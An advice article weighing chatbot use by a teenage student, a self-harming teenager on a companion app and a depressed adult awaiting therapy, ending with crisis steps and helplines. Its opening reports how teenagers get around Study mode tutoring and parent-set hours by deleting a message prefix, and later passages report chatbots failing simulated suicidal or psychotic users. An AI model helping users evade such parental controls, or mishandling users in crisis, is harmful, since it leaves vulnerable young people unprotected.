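Her parents should probably let her use the chatbot. Her account should have her real date of birth and be linked to a parent's account. Her phone should have no companion apps on it and stay out of her bedroom at night. She and her parents should also agree that the chatbot explains problems and she solves them, since students who let a chatbot do the work can end up learning less. The software won't enforce that agreement. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, teenagers can skip the tutoring in ChatGPT's Study mode by using the "Show me the answer" option, and they can get around the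 study hours a parent has set by deleting a short prefix from the message.

The institute would object to this decision, and its concerns about crisis conversations are serious, but a girl who asks about quadratic equations at the kitchen table is unlikely to have such a conversation. The larger worry is that her use will change, as Adam Raine's did, so her parents should occasionally check when she uses the chatbot and keep asking what she talks to it about.

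If they learned that she had been hurting herself, that would matter much more than a new headline about someone else's child, and it would reverse the decision. She should then stop using the chatbot alone, even for homework, until she has seen a doctor or therapist and they have agreed on a plan.

### A teenager with a history of self-harm who confides in a companion chatbot

A 16-year-old harmed himself last year and now talks to a character on a companion app every night. His parents find out and read that such apps did badly in tests with simulated suicidal users, but he tells them the character is the only one who listens.

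He should stop using the app. His history puts him at higher risk, the app is the kind that did worst, and nobody has shown that it helps teenagers like him. AACAP advises closer supervision for teenagers with depression or other mental health problems.

But deleting it in anger that evening could make things worse. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation in a crisis may effectively abandon the user, and suddenly taking away his main source of comfort might have a similar effect. His parents should first ask him directly whether he is thinking about suicide. If he isn't in immediate danger, they can arrange an appointment within days, keep the phone out of his room at night, and agree on a date to stop and a person he can contact at 11 p.m. instead. With his agreement, they can show the conversations to his therapist, who may learn things he hasn't been able to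 say aloud.

This plan assumes that home is safe. The American Psychological Association notes that some young people turn to these tools because they have no trusted adult or live in an unsafe home. For them, a school counsellor or another relative should take the lead.

He could keep using the app as part of his treatment if it turned out to be a supervised program from his clinic, with staff who review worrying conversations, rather than a companion chatbot. A promise from the app's maker that the next version will be safer wouldn't be enough to change the decision.

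### An adult on a waiting list for therapy

A 34-year-old with moderate depression has four months to wait. She has never been suicidal, lives with a partner and wants something to help in the evenings. She has read about people who became deluded while using ChatGPT.

The evidence is better for her than for either teenager, because trials of purpose-built chatbots found some benefit for adults over a few weeks or months. But the American Psychological Association still treats it as an open question whether AI tools can safely support people on long waiting lists. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* tested a scripted chatbot that offered a single 30-minute session to people waiting for eating disorder treatment. InsideOut Institute's *‘It gave me hope’* reports that nearly all the chatbot's users later started treatment and that their symptoms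 improved. The institute is describing its own team's chatbot, though, and half an hour with fixed replies is very different from four months of open conversation with ChatGPT.

A purpose-built chatbot is therefore worth trying for a limited time each evening. The MHRA, which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, suggests checking what a mental health tool claims to do, who it is for, whether there is evidence that it works, what happens to the data and whether it is a regulated medical device. She should keep her place on the waiting list, tell her doctor which app she uses, and ask her partner to tell her if she starts sleeping less or becomes convinced of something strange. If she uses a general-purpose chatbot, it is safer to give it a specific task, such as listing what to raise at her first appointment, than to talk to it until she feels better.

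A past episode of psychosis or mania would reverse this decision, because chatbots did worst in tests with simulated users who had those symptoms. She should then ask her doctor for help sooner, and not use a chatbot for support unless a clinician who knows her history recommends it.

### If someone is at risk now

If someone may be about to hurt themselves, or already has, call the emergency services (911 in the United States, 999 in the United Kingdom). Stay with them, and move anything they might use to hurt themselves out of reach.

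For less immediate danger, Saltz and Leibowicz describe a method called "Question, Persuade, and Refer", which people without clinical training can learn. The helper asks plainly whether the person is thinking about suicide and whether they have a plan, listens without arguing, and offers to help them find support. The helper then makes the call with the person instead of just handing over a number. In the United States, people can call or text 988. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, they can call Samaritans on 116 123 at any hour. Find a Helpline lists services elsewhere.

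A person who refuses to call a helpline may find it easier to accept a doctor, a relative or a friend who can come over. If their life is in immediate danger, you should call the emergency services even if they object. You shouldn't leave a chatbot to watch over them while you look for help. It helps to keep the conversations if you can, since a clinician may want to see them, but working out what the chatbot did can wait until the person is safe.
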